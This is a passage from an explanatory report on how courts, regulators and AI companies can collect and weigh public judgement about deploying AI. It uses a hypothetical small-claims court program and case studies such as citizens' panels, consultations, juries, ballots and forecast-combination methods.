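- When does this estimate expire? If the supplier replaces the model in March, error rates from January describe a program that the court no longer uses.

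## Collecting public judgement for AI deployment decisions

A small-claims court deciding whether to use an AI program could first commission a poll, invite comments on its website or assemble a panel of residents. It could also let people vote online on one another's statements, or ask the local council to hold a referendum. These methods reach different people, and participants receive different amounts of information beforehand, so the methods can produce different results for the same program.

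| Method | Who takes part | What they learn first | What comes out | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion poll | A sample that matches the population | A sentence or two | Percentages | Answers depend on the wording and order of the questions |
| Open consultation | Anyone who chooses to reply | Whatever they decide to read | Counts and written arguments | Campaigns recruit people to reply |
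| Citizens' panel | A dozen to a hundred or so people, usually picked partly by lot | Days of evidence and discussion | Recommendations, with reasons | The organiser picks the question and the witnesses, and may ignore the answer |
| Online voting on statements | Volunteers or a recruited sample | Mostly other people's statements | A list of statements that many people support | Vague statements do well, and staff rewrite the winners |
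| Binding vote | Registered voters who turn out | News and campaign leaflets | A decision | A yes or no doesn't record why people voted that way |

The court would hold a panel to hear people's reasons and conditions after they have learned how the program works. A panel is too small to measure accurately how many people hold a view. If 14 of 18 randomly chosen members favour the program, the share in the whole population could be anywhere from about 52% to 94%. A poll of 1,000 randomly chosen people estimates a percentage to within about three points.

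### Cambridge's lay board on recombinant DNA

In 1976 Harvard University planned a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for recombinant DNA research, which joins DNA from different organisms. Some scientists feared that altered bacteria could escape and cause disease. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* recounts that the City Council held two packed public hearings and then voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium. The moratorium covered experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, the two strictest of four levels. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*, the council later extended it by three months. The council also created the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, a group of residents, to recommend a policy.

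Some people wanted the board to include supporters, opponents and neutral citizens. The city manager rejected this because it would set members against one another, as he explained in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976). He chose residents from outside the dispute, including a public health nurse and an infectious disease doctor, and asked them whether P3 research might harm public health in the city. This left out whether scientists should be altering living things at all, and the board later acknowledged that the controversy raised philosophical issues beyond its task.

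The members spent about four months hearing from scientists on both sides. They then recommended allowing P3 research under the federal guidelines with some extra conditions, and the council made their proposals law in February 1977 (Dalton, *City Council Approves DNA Research*). George Wald and Matthew Meselson, Harvard scientists on opposite sides of the dispute, both told The Harvard Crimson that they were impressed with the board's work.

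According to the National Library of Medicine, Cambridge went beyond the federal rules by requiring that the committees overseeing the research include a representative of laboratory technicians and that everyone doing the work have specific safety training. Technicians would be among the first to fall ill if something escaped, and they would know which precautions people skipped on a busy day. A second citizens' group then monitored the research. *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals* (Dahl, 1977) describes members of the first board advising the second group that December.

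Recombinant DNA research has not caused the epidemics people feared, and Cambridge became a centre of the biotechnology industry. This doesn't show that the board judged the danger better than scientists did, since many scientists also thought the research could go ahead safely. But the board found precautions that the federal guidelines had left out. Unlike many later panels, it also had a council that stopped the riskier experiments while it worked and then acted on its advice.

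### British views on mitochondrial donation

Some women carry faults in the DNA of their mitochondria, the small structures that supply cells with energy, and can pass serious diseases on to their children. Doctors can avoid this by moving the nuclear DNA from the mother's egg or embryo into a donor's egg or embryo with healthy mitochondria. The child has DNA from three people, and a daughter can pass the donor's mitochondrial DNA to her own children. In 2012 British law allowed the procedure only in research. The government asked the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which regulates fertility clinics, to gather public views on using it in treatment.

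The HFEA used five methods, at a total cost of £220,000, according to Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation projects.

| Method | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Workshops that met twice, in three cities | About 90, recruited to reflect the population | Support, with conditions |
| Face-to-face survey | 979, a representative sample | Over half positive |
| Two open meetings | 92 who chose to come | Mostly positive |
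| Focus group and one interview | 7 people affected by mitochondrial disease | Mostly positive |
| Open online questionnaire and letters | 1,836 who chose to reply | More opposed than in favour |

At the first workshop in each city, people learned the biology from a cartoon, a quiz and a scientist. At the second, they discussed the ethics with a bioethicist and voted three times. They supported the techniques if there was a fuller assessment of safety, better public information and fair access to treatment. They also wanted doctors to use the techniques only to produce a healthy child.

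The HFEA announced that it had found "broad support". In *Broad Public Support for "3-Parent Babies" and Crossing the Human Germline?*, Cussins and Shanks (2013) accused it of misrepresenting its own data. They wrote for the Center for Genetics and Society, which disputes the usual story about IVF. Of the 1,235 people who answered the main question online, 349 found both techniques acceptable, 106 agreed with caveats and 502 found them unacceptable. Opponents (41%) therefore outnumbered supporters (37%), but were not the majority that Cussins and Shanks claimed. About 300 of another 503 letters and emails were opposed. Even if all the others were favourable, opponents would outnumber supporters by about 800 to 660 in total.

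In *Evaluation of the project*, the independent evaluators Watermeyer and Rowe (2013) attributed the gap to the methods, arguing that a questionnaire tends to get instant reactions, while people at workshops can ask questions and think for longer. But people in the survey hadn't spent days deliberating either, and over half of them were positive. The difference probably has more to do with who replied. In *Please respond urgently to consultation on mitochondrial disease*, the anti-abortion group SPUC asked supporters to respond and offered them a briefing with simple points to make. BioNews, a publication about genetics and fertility, also encouraged its readers to reply. In its own poll, which anyone could answer, two-thirds supported the techniques.

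The questionnaire was therefore a poor measure of public opinion, but it revealed objections of principle. Many opponents thought that any manipulation of embryos outside the body was unethical, or that the techniques interfered with the natural or spiritual side of reproduction. The HFEA had to consider those arguments on their merits, regardless of how many people made them.

Cussins and Shanks also criticised the more favourable results. The survey began with general questions about medical research before reaching the ethically difficult ones, which may have encouraged positive answers. Organisers also dropped a reference to one study after it worried some participants. Watermeyer and Rowe describe a related problem at the second workshops, where a video mentioned possible spinal problems that participants hadn't heard about at the first, and no scientist was there to answer questions.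 One participant wrote of feeling "manoeuvred to a decision somewhat".

In March 2013 the HFEA advised the government that the public broadly supported mitochondria replacement, and proposed safeguards that reflected the conditions raised in the workshops. The health minister accepted most of the advice that July (Soubry (2013), in *Mitochondria replacement*). Parliament passed the regulations in February 2015, and ten years later doctors in Newcastle reported the first eight births. In *Public dialogue*, an account from the programme that helped pay for the consultation, Humphris-Bach (2015) calls public views "crucial" to the change. That may overstate their influence, because in 2008 Parliament had already given ministers the power to make such regulations. The consultation probably affected the safeguards more than the decision.

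An Australian panel later reached a similar conclusion. *Public attitudes towards novel reproductive technologies* reports that, after hearing evidence, 11 of the panel's 14 members thought doctors should be able to use mitochondrial donation.

### Juries that chose between accuracy and explanation

The most useful panels for the small-claims court are two citizens' juries that met in Manchester and Coventry in early 2019, described in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste et al., 2021). Each jury of 18 people spent five days considering whether an AI system should explain its decisions even if that makes them less accurate. The organisers picked the jurors from 451 applicants to match the English population on age, sex, ethnicity, education, employment and comfort with automated decisions. Three independent overseers checked the materials for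 bias, and each juror received £500.

Jurors considered four settings and chose one of three imaginary systems for each. The first system gave a full explanation but was less accurate than a human expert. The second gave a partial explanation and was as accurate as the expert. The third was more accurate than the expert but gave no explanation.

| Setting | Full explanation, least accurate | Partial explanation | No explanation, most accurate |
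|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Choosing job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In medicine, jurors overwhelmingly chose accuracy over explanations, often because a correct decision could save a life. One group compared a kidney match to winning the lottery, where nobody needs to know the order in which the balls came up. In criminal justice, 28 of 36 jurors gave up some accuracy for an explanation. They thought explanations could help people improve their prospects and help humans notice bias in the system. Small claims are more like criminal justice than kidney matching, so the court shouldn't assume that claimants would choose the program with the fewest errors.

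The juries agreed closely except on recruitment. Manchester's jurors split evenly among the three systems, while 14 of Coventry's 18 chose the middle one. Both juries had the same facilitators and heard the same presentations, so the difference came from chance, the jurors or their discussions. Most jurors had applied through a job website, which might have influenced their views on AI in hiring.

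The organisers set the accuracy levels to make the choice clear, not to match measurements of real systems. If the small-claims program could give a true account of its reasoning without losing accuracy, nobody would have to choose. The court should find out whether the trade-off exists before asking claimants to make it.

The juries had some effect on official advice. HeRC, a health research centre, reports that jurors met policymakers at a workshop that May. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, drew on the juries in an interim report, ICO (2019). Its 2020 guidance told organisations to consider the setting when they explain AI decisions. The guidance isn't legally binding, so companies don't have to explain more than the law already requires.

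### Public input at AI companies

Anthropic trains its models partly on a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to criticise and improve its own answers. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to help write one. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes the experiment. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each.

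The researchers considered more than total votes when they picked statements. Polis sorts people into groups that vote alike, and it can score a statement by multiplying together the share of each group that agrees with it. Suppose 95% of a 900-person group and 20% of a 100-person group agree with a statement. Its overall support is 87.5%, but its score is only 0.95 × 0.2, or 0.19. A statement that 70% of each group supports scores 0.49 and ranks higher.

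The scoring gives some protection to minorities that form their own group, which partly addresses the concern in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) that the process is a kind of majority rule. But it doesn't protect a minority that is too small or scattered to form one.

Staff combined and rewrote the chosen statements as principles, about half of which overlapped with Anthropic's. The researchers then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. The two did about equally well in tests of language and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful and harmless. The public's model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test for social stereotypes, but nobody knows which principles were responsible. *C3AI* (2025) pointed out that researchers had yet to investigate how closely such models follow individual principles in their constitutions.

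The public's model was an experiment, and Anthropic kept its own constitution. When it trained its Claude 3 models, it added one principle from the exercise, about being accessible to people with disabilities.

OpenAI instead compared public judgements with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. If this means they agreed on 80% of pairs of answers, random rankings would have scored 50%. The model had also learned from human preferences in training, so some of the agreement may not come from the Model Spec.

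Participants disagreed with the Model Spec most about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the changes their feedback suggested, postponed others and rejected the rest on principle or for practical reasons. It didn't show participants the final proposals, so they couldn't correct any misreading of their views. They had also judged each AI answer by itself, without considering, for example, how someone could use looser rules on political content to manipulate millions of voters.

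Also in 2025, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab announced a forum with companies including Meta, Oracle and PayPal to hear what the public thinks about AI agents. Like the other company exercises, it is advisory.

### Binding votes on data centres

Local votes on data centres, which house the computers AI runs on, can be binding. On 3 November 2026, Americans decided 41 local measures on the subject. *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters favoured limits in all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Nine measures were non-binding, so limits won 31 of the 32 binding votes. The results included five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums.

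These victories don't show that nearly all Americans oppose data centres. Such measures usually reach the ballot where people are already arguing about a project, and four of the 41 concerned separate pieces of land in Wilmington, Ohio.

Votes on data centres also reveal little about what people think of AI. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) describes concerns about electricity costs, land use and local control, while *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) emphasises anger over utility costs and pollution. Someone who uses a chatbot every day could vote for a ban because she doesn't want a higher electricity bill, so a regulator would be wrong to count her vote as evidence that chatbots are dangerous.

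The votes are much better evidence of whether residents consent to living beside the building. But people in the next town, where the developer may go instead, had no say, and neither did AI users elsewhere who might benefit from the computing power.

A ballot measure can include conditions. Voters in Perry, Ohio, required developers of very large data centres who want certain tax incentives to give the community financial guarantees. A referendum on the small-claims program could likewise allow it only if every claimant can choose a human judge. The organisers would first need to know which condition mattered most to people. A panel or the survey questions that separate kinds of objection could help them find out.

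### Whether deliberation makes people more accurate

Discussion can improve people's answers to factual questions. In an experiment published in 2018, Joaquin Navajas and colleagues asked 5,180 people in Buenos Aires questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone, then discussed some of the questions in groups of five and agreed on answers. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers.

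If the court had no test results, it could therefore estimate the program's error rate better by asking several small groups than by running a poll. But people had some relevant knowledge of the Eiffel Tower to share, and claimants who have never seen the program have much less. A few hundred test cases would give a better estimate than the groups or the poll.

On political questions, deliberation sometimes makes people more moderate. In 2019 researchers brought 523 American voters together for a long weekend of discussion with balanced briefing materials. The share of Republicans who wanted to make undocumented immigrants return to their home countries fell from 79% to 40%. But the group's political mix matters. In 2005 Cass Sunstein and two colleagues had liberals from Boulder, Colorado, and conservatives from Colorado Springs discuss climate change and other issues in separate groups,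 and both sides became more extreme.

People can also grow more worried as they learn more. During Britain's public debate on genetically modified crops in 2003, the organisers recruited 77 people who had taken little interest in the subject and had them meet twice, with time in between to learn more. They came to accept some possible benefits, especially in medicine, but their concerns about risk hardened. So deliberation may not reduce public concern, even when a company expects it to.

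Discussion can make people's views more moderate without making them more accurate. If the program's true error rate is 3 in 100, and a discussion moves two people from guesses of 2 and 20 to a shared guess of 11, the first person's guess is now less accurate. No test can settle how much a human hearing is worth, but the court can check whether people understood the facts, can answer the main objections to their view, and hold the same view a month later.

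The mitochondrial workshops show how much the choice of material could matter. After the first round, 47% of participants said their views had changed at least somewhat, and after the second, 65% did. The evaluators didn't ask in which direction. When they asked what had influenced people at the second round, 28 of the 83 mentioned the videos, one of which showed someone with the disease, and 22 mentioned the bioethicist. Only two mentioned the handouts, which the organisers had revised several times to make them neutral.

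People should know how terrible mitochondrial disease is before they judge a treatment for it. But an accurate video can still influence them far more than an equally important fact in a handout. The choice of speakers may matter too, as at the Harvard event on AI and extinction. If the court shows its panel a film about a claimant who waited two years for a hearing, it should also show one about a claimant who lost because of a computer's mistake. Better still, it could hold two panels, show them the films in opposite orders, and record everyone's views before and after. If both panels reach the same conclusion, the order of the evidence probably didn't decide it.

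### Advice that nobody has to follow

Critics argue that these exercises give a decision legitimacy without giving the public any power. The organiser can choose the question, the participants and the evidence, ignore any advice it dislikes, and still say that it consulted the public. In 1969, the American planner Sherry Arnstein called consultation a form of tokenism if the public had no assurance that officials would act on its views.

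Participants often suspect this too. Only about half the people at the mitochondrial workshops thought the events were likely to influence government policy. In Cardiff, over two-thirds were unsure after the first workshop. Some people said the government had already made up its mind.

The choice of participants can affect a citizens' jury's result. All 21 members of a 2022 British jury on editing the genes of human embryos were patients with genetic conditions or their relatives, according to Wellcome Connecting Science's *Evaluation Report UK Citizens Jury on Human Embryo Editing* (2023). It makes sense to ask the people who would use a treatment, but their vote can't be taken as the public's.

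People can also exaggerate what a panel recommended. All the jurors in the UK citizens' jury on human embryo editing thought that the government should consider debating a change in the law, though a minority didn't want the debate yet. *What's the use of the UK Citizens jury on human embryo editing?* (2024), by a campaigner against such editing, describes this as a vote to ask the government to change the law. It also cites scholars who doubt that such exercises influence policy at all.

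AI companies have more control than most organisers because they both run the exercise and own the product. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that public feedback can help "keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves. That is a lot to expect when the company picks the prompts and decides which changes to adopt. OpenAI acknowledges that an update process with many automated parts may not be legitimate enough.

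One reply is that without such exercises, the company's staff would decide by themselves. This is a good reason to ask the public, but it doesn't entitle the company to say that the public approved the result.

A better reply is that panels shouldn't have the final say, because nobody elected their members or can vote them out. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that other citizens have no reason to obey a small panel merely because its members were chosen by lot and thought hard. On this view, company exercises are flawed mainly because the people who make the decisions don't answer to the public, and less because the panel lacks power. In Cambridge, residents who disliked the board's proposals could vote against the councillors who adopted them, whereas chatbot users who dislike a company's decisions can only stop using the chatbot.

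Ireland dealt with the problem by following a citizens' assembly with a binding referendum. The assembly heard evidence and worked out what a new abortion law might look like. In 2017, 64% of its members voted to allow abortion without restriction as to reason, at least in early pregnancy. The government then held a referendum on removing the constitutional ban, which would make such a law possible, and 66% of voters agreed.

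The small-claims court can't hold a referendum on every piece of software, but it can say in advance which choices are still open and promise to answer each recommendation publicly. It should also explain who decides how much risk is acceptable. If it has already signed a contract for the program, it can still ask a panel whether claimants should be able to choose a human judge, but it shouldn't pretend to ask whether to use the program.

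## Combining moral reactions with expert estimates

Suppose the small-claims court has its engineers' estimate of the program's risk and a survey in which most claimants are repelled by the idea of a machine judge. Before combining them, the court has to decide how to use the claimants' answers. It could treat their revulsion as a sign of hidden harm, average their guesses about errors with the engineers' figure, or ask them how much risk they would accept. Some claimants will also have objections unrelated to risk. All the rates and costs in the court's examples below are invented.

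### Revulsion as a sign of harm

Suppose the engineers think there is a 10% chance that the program will do serious harm. Suppose also that people recoil from 80% of technologies that do serious harm and from 50% of those that don't. Out of 1,000 technologies with the same 10% risk, about 100 will do serious harm, and people will recoil from 80 of those and from 450 of the other 900. So 80 of the 530 technologies people recoil from, or about 15%, do serious harm, and the court should raise its estimate from 10% to 15%.

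Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a shortcut:

odds of harm after the reaction = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is 80% divided by 50%, or 1.6. A 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 1.6 gives 1.6 to 9, which is a probability of 1.6 / (1.6 + 9), again about 15%. Other rates give quite different answers from the same 10% starting point.

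| People recoil from this share of harmful technologies | And this share of harmless ones | Likelihood ratio | Chance of harm if people recoil | Chance of harm if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 1.6 | 15% | 4% |
| 80% | 20% | 4 | 31% | 3% |
| 20% | 5% | 4 | 31% | 9% |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 60% | 0.5 | 5% | 16% |

The second and third rows have the same likelihood ratio, so revulsion is equally informative in both. But in the third row people seldom recoil from anything, so their calm lowers the chance of harm only from 10% to 9%. Asbestos fits this case. In the last row people recoil mostly from things that turn out well, so their revulsion is a mildly good sign.

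Nobody knows the real rates, and we can't estimate them from famous past technologies because historians didn't pick those at random. The court can still use a range of ratios. If it thinks the ratio is between 1 and 4, the chance of harm is between 10% and 31%. If it would make the same decision at 10% as at 31%, it doesn't need a more precise ratio.

Adjusting the engineers' estimate for claimants' reactions can count the same evidence twice. The engineers may have chosen 10% partly because the program never asks claimants a follow-up question, and claimants may recoil for the same reason. In that case, the court should use the rates at which people recoil from harmful and harmless programs that never ask follow-up questions. If people recoil from 90% of both kinds, the ratio is 1 and the estimate should stay at 10%. The court should therefore show the engineers the claimants' reasons and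 ask which ones they already took into account.

Reactions from several groups can provide more evidence than a reaction from one. If clerks, claimants and advice workers all recoil, and each group has its own grounds, the court can multiply the odds by 1.6 three times, which raises a probability of 10% to 31%. If all three groups are reacting to the same television report, the court should multiply only once.

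### Averaging two estimates of the error rate

When claimants give a number, the court can average it with the engineers' number. In 1969 the economists John Bates and Clive Granger worked out how to weight two forecasts so that their combination has the smallest expected squared error. Let *e* be the typical size of the expert's error, *l* the typical size of the lay error, *r* the correlation between the two errors, and *w* the weight on the lay estimate. The expert gets the remaining weight, 1 − *w*. Then:

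combined error² = (1 − *w*)² × *e*² + *w*² × *l*² + 2*w*(1 − *w*) × *r* × *e* × *l*

The value of *w* that makes this smallest is:

best lay weight = (*e*² − *r* × *e* × *l*) / (*e*² + *l*² − 2 × *r* × *e* × *l*)

If the lay error is twice the expert's, this simplifies to (1 − 2*r*) / (5 − 4*r*). In the table, an error of 1 is the court's error if it used the expert alone.

| Correlation between the errors | Best lay weight | Error with the best weight | Error with a 50:50 average |
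|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.89 | 1.12 |
| 0.25 | 12.5% | 0.97 | 1.22 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.32 |
| 0.8 | −33% | 0.89 | 1.43 |

If the public's errors are typically twice as large as the expert's but independent of them, the public's estimate should get a fifth of the weight, because its errors partly cancel the expert's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the public's estimate behaves like the expert's with random noise added, so including it doesn't improve accuracy.

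The negative weight makes sense if both groups tend to err in the same direction and the public errs further, because the court then does best by moving its estimate away from the public's. When the engineers say 3 errors in 100 and claimants say 6, the best estimate is 2. *The forecast combination puzzle* (Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues) shows that both weights stay between 0 and 1 only if the correlation between the two groups' errors is below the smaller error divided by the larger, which is 0.5 in this example. No sensible court would use a negative weight, since it would need to know the correlation far more precisely than it ever will.

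More ordinary weights also work poorly when we don't know precisely what they should be. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, reviewed more than 50 years of research and found that simple averages are hard to beat, even with methods that should in theory be superior. Claeskens and colleagues explain that this happens because forecasters have to estimate the weights from past data, and mistakes in those weights add to the combined forecast's error. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) still describes the performance of the theoretically best weights as poor.

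The studies mostly compare forecasting methods of roughly similar quality, so they may not justify splitting the difference between engineers and claimants. Wang and colleagues warn that inaccurate forecasts can make a combination worse. If lay and expert errors are independent, a 50:50 average is more accurate than the expert estimate alone only when the lay error is less than about 1.7 times the expert's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the limit falls to about 1.3 times.

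The formula also assumes that neither group is systematically too high or too low. If claimants usually overestimate errors, the court has to correct for that before averaging. Once there are test results, the formula gives claimants' guesses almost no weight. An error rate of 3% measured on 500 cases is typically off by about 0.8 percentage points. If claimants' guesses are typically off by 10 points and their errors are independent of the test's, the best weight for their guesses is about 0.6%. Their guesses matter more when nobody has tested anything, or when they have reason to think that the test cases were unlike real ones.

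### Why a thousand people may count as three

In 1906 the British scientist Francis Galton collected 787 guesses of an ox's weight from a competition at a livestock show. Wang and colleagues recount that the middle guess was within nine pounds of the true weight. The competitors had all looked at the ox, and some of them were butchers or farmers. Guesses that were too high offset guesses that were too low.

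Errors cancel out much less when people tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 1,000 claimants guess the program's error rate, and the correlation between any two people's errors is 0.3. Their average guess is then about as accurate as that of three people whose errors are independent. Adding another million claimants would hardly improve it. Real forecasts are almost always positively correlated, often highly so, according to *Combining Forecasts* (2020).

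The same problem affects votes. The French mathematician Condorcet proved in 1785 that as a group grows, its majority becomes more likely to be right, with the probability approaching 100%, if each person is more likely to be right than wrong and their votes are independent. If each person has a 55% chance of being right about whether the program makes more mistakes than judges, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 84% of the time, and the majority in a group of 1,001 is right more than 99.9% of the time. If each person has only a 45% chance, the majority in the larger group is almost certainly wrong.

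The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake because they have seen the same misleading evidence. A secret ballot therefore doesn't make votes independent in the sense the theorem requires. In a more realistic version of the theorem, even a very large group is only as reliable as the evidence its members share. If newspaper coverage of AI courts points the wrong way 30% of the time and everyone relies on it, a majority of the country will be right at most 70% of the time.

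The court would usually learn more from a few people in different positions than from a larger survey. A clerk sees incomplete forms, an advice worker sees people who gave up before filing, and a bailiff sees what happens after the verdict. The court should record each person's view before they meet, because discussion makes their mistakes more alike, even though it also gives each of them more information.

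Condorcet's theorem also requires that the question have a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote. "Does the program make more mistakes than judges?" has such an answer, but "Is the program acceptable?" could be about accuracy, fairness, or what claimants would prefer, and a majority can't be reliably right about a question with three meanings. Philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have correct answers at all, though a standard that a society had already settled on would be enough for the theorem. Even if there is a moral truth about machine judges, the court would still need some reason to think that most people are more likely than not to find it.

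### How high the chance of harm must be

To decide whether a 15% chance of harm is enough reason to forbid the program, the court can reuse the threshold it applied to its engineers' tests. Forbidding the program is the better choice when the chance of harm is above *R* / (*A* + *R*), where *A* is how bad it would be to allow a harmful program and *R* is how bad it would be to reject a good one.

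The court can combine this threshold with the likelihood ratio. It should restrict the program when:

likelihood ratio × *p* / (1 − *p*) > *R* / *A*

where *p* is the engineers' estimate before anyone considers the public's reaction. Suppose they say 8%. If wrongly allowing the program is nine times as bad as wrongly forbidding it, the threshold is 10%. Any likelihood ratio above about 1.3 is enough to change the decision, so revulsion with a ratio of 1.6, which moves the estimate to 12%, changes it. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50% and the ratio would have to be 11.5. I know of no reaction to any technology that anyone has shown to be so informative.

 

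A weak sign of harm can therefore decide a close case but should barely affect the others. The alternative to the program also matters a lot, because a long wait for a judge increases *R* and so raises the threshold.

### Letting the public choose the acceptable level

Engineers can estimate *p*, but *A* and *R* depend on how bad people think each mistake would be. This suggests that experts should supply the probability of harm and the public should decide how much risk is acceptable. Established industries already do something similar through governments. *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, a study by the think tank CFG, reports that government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk in nuclear energy, aviation, food and medicines.

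AI has no such agreed levels. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI companies and safety organisations have set their own risk tolerances instead, taking over a decision that needs democratic deliberation. It attributes this partly to their preoccupation with an AI arms race and "speculative" existential risks. The objection to who decides is reasonable whether or not those risks are speculative, though a public that got to decide might also worry about them.

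The division is harder to carry out than it sounds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), which covers the most advanced general-purpose models, lists three value judgements behind any acceptable level of risk: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much to count the cost of precautions, and how to handle uncertainty in all of these. A single number therefore can't suit every use, since someone may accept a 1 in 1,000 risk of death from a cancer treatment but refuse the same risk from a shopping assistant.

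A fixed limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Partly for this reason, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends that risk levels inform decisions without settling them automatically. It proposes using risk levels to help set capability thresholds, which concern what a model can do and are easier to test than its chance of causing a disaster.

Experts also cannot finish their part before the public starts, because they need to know which harms to estimate. The public needs to know what it would give up for each level of safety. The court could first ask its panel which harms matter, then have the engineers estimate them, and then offer the panel a concrete choice: "Would you accept five more wrong verdicts in every 1,000 if it cut the wait from two years to one month?" People can answer that more sensibly than a question about the highest probability of error they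 would tolerate.

### Is AI 4,000 times riskier than flying?

An Australian survey shows how badly comparing an expert probability with a public standard can go wrong. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports that 94% of 933 Australians expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. He writes that flying kills about 150 people a year, and that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier by expert forecasters' estimates and 30,000 times riskier by AI experts' estimates.

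The forecasts he cites match those from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Rose Hadshar published with the Forecasting Research Institute. The calculation below comes close to both of his ratios, though his team may have done it differently. It assumes a world population of 8 billion, counts a catastrophe short of extinction as killing 10% of people, and spreads the deaths over 75 years.

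| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Expected deaths | 44 million | 312 million |
| Expected deaths per year | 590,000 | 4.2 million |
| Ratio to 150 deaths a year | about 3,900 | about 28,000 |

About two-thirds of the superforecasters' 44 million expected deaths come from the 0.38% chance of extinction. The average combines a large chance of no such catastrophe with a small chance of billions of deaths. Noetel compares the risk to five Dreamliners crashing every day, but nobody in the tournament predicted a steady toll like that.

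He also describes this as the risk that Australians "currently face", but the superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.01%, and of extinction at 0.0001%. Over the eight years to 2030, the same calculation gives about 70 times the risk of flying using the superforecasters' figures, and about 3,500 times using the AI experts'. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, so their short-term figures may be too low, but the ratio of 4,000 depends heavily on events much later in the century.

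The aviation figure is also questionable. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), counted 394 deaths on board in 2025 and 244 in 2024. Dividing by the 2025 figure instead of 150 lowers the superforecasters' ratio to about 1,500. Averaging over more years would help Noetel's case, because IATA's *Safety Report* (2026) lists only one fatal accident in 2023.

None of these corrections closes the gap. If the forecasts are even roughly right, AI falls far short of aviation's safety record. The public standard is the weaker part of the argument, because hardly anyone would tell a pollster that AI should be less safe than an aeroplane, especially when the question doesn't mention what people would have to give up for the extra safety. Some of the 94% may also have been thinking of a chatbot or a driverless car rather than human extinction.

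Noetel's questions about trade-offs are more useful. Of those surveyed, 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Half wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years. By the threshold formula, people who refuse that trade-off treat the catastrophe as more than 99 times as bad as losing the benefits. That isn't an extreme view of an event that could kill hundreds of millions of people. But if much of the other half would accept the trade-off, the survey doesn't identify a level of risk that the public as a whole accepts.

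Survey results also depend on which answers people can choose. *Australians support AI innovation, but safety must come first* (Calabrese, 2026) describes a survey for a safety campaign in which most Australians preferred balanced regulation. When the pollsters removed that option, 69% chose strict rules, so a government could quote either result as the public's will.

### Whether experts know more about values

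If the public can't agree on an acceptable level, experts should inform the choice but not make it. An engineer can tell the court that a full explanation of each verdict would double the program's cost, and a judge knows what a rushed hearing does to a nervous claimant. People who learn such facts may change their minds about what they want. But once everyone has heard the facts, an engineer's preference for speed over a human hearing deserves no more weight than a claimant's preference for the opposite.

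Perhaps the court should ask specialists in ethics instead, but nobody can check a moral philosopher's record the way a weather forecaster's can be checked against the weather. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in 1972 that people who know the moral arguments well and have time to think about them should reach sound conclusions more often than others. He may be right about spotting contradictions and bad arguments, but training doesn't remove ordinary weaknesses. In 2012 Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order in which professional philosophers read moral dilemmas affected their judgements about as much as it affected other people's.

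Even if some people have real moral expertise, it doesn't follow that they should decide. The American philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people may judge political questions better than others. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he rejects rule by the competent because nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt, and those left out could fairly object to being ruled by them. A court can ask an ethicist to find the flaws in its reasoning without giving her the deciding vote.

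### When a principle should override a favourable estimate

Suppose the program would get only 1 case in 100 wrong if it secretly read claimants' private messages. Most people would refuse to allow this, and better test results wouldn't change their answer. They are applying a *moral constraint*, a rule against doing something even when it would produce better results overall.

The court should apply such a constraint before the calculation, by ruling out the versions of the program that violate it, and then weigh the benefits and drawbacks of the rest. If it instead added a large number to *A*, enough small benefits could outweigh that number. With enough claimants, saving each of them ten minutes would justify reading one person's messages.

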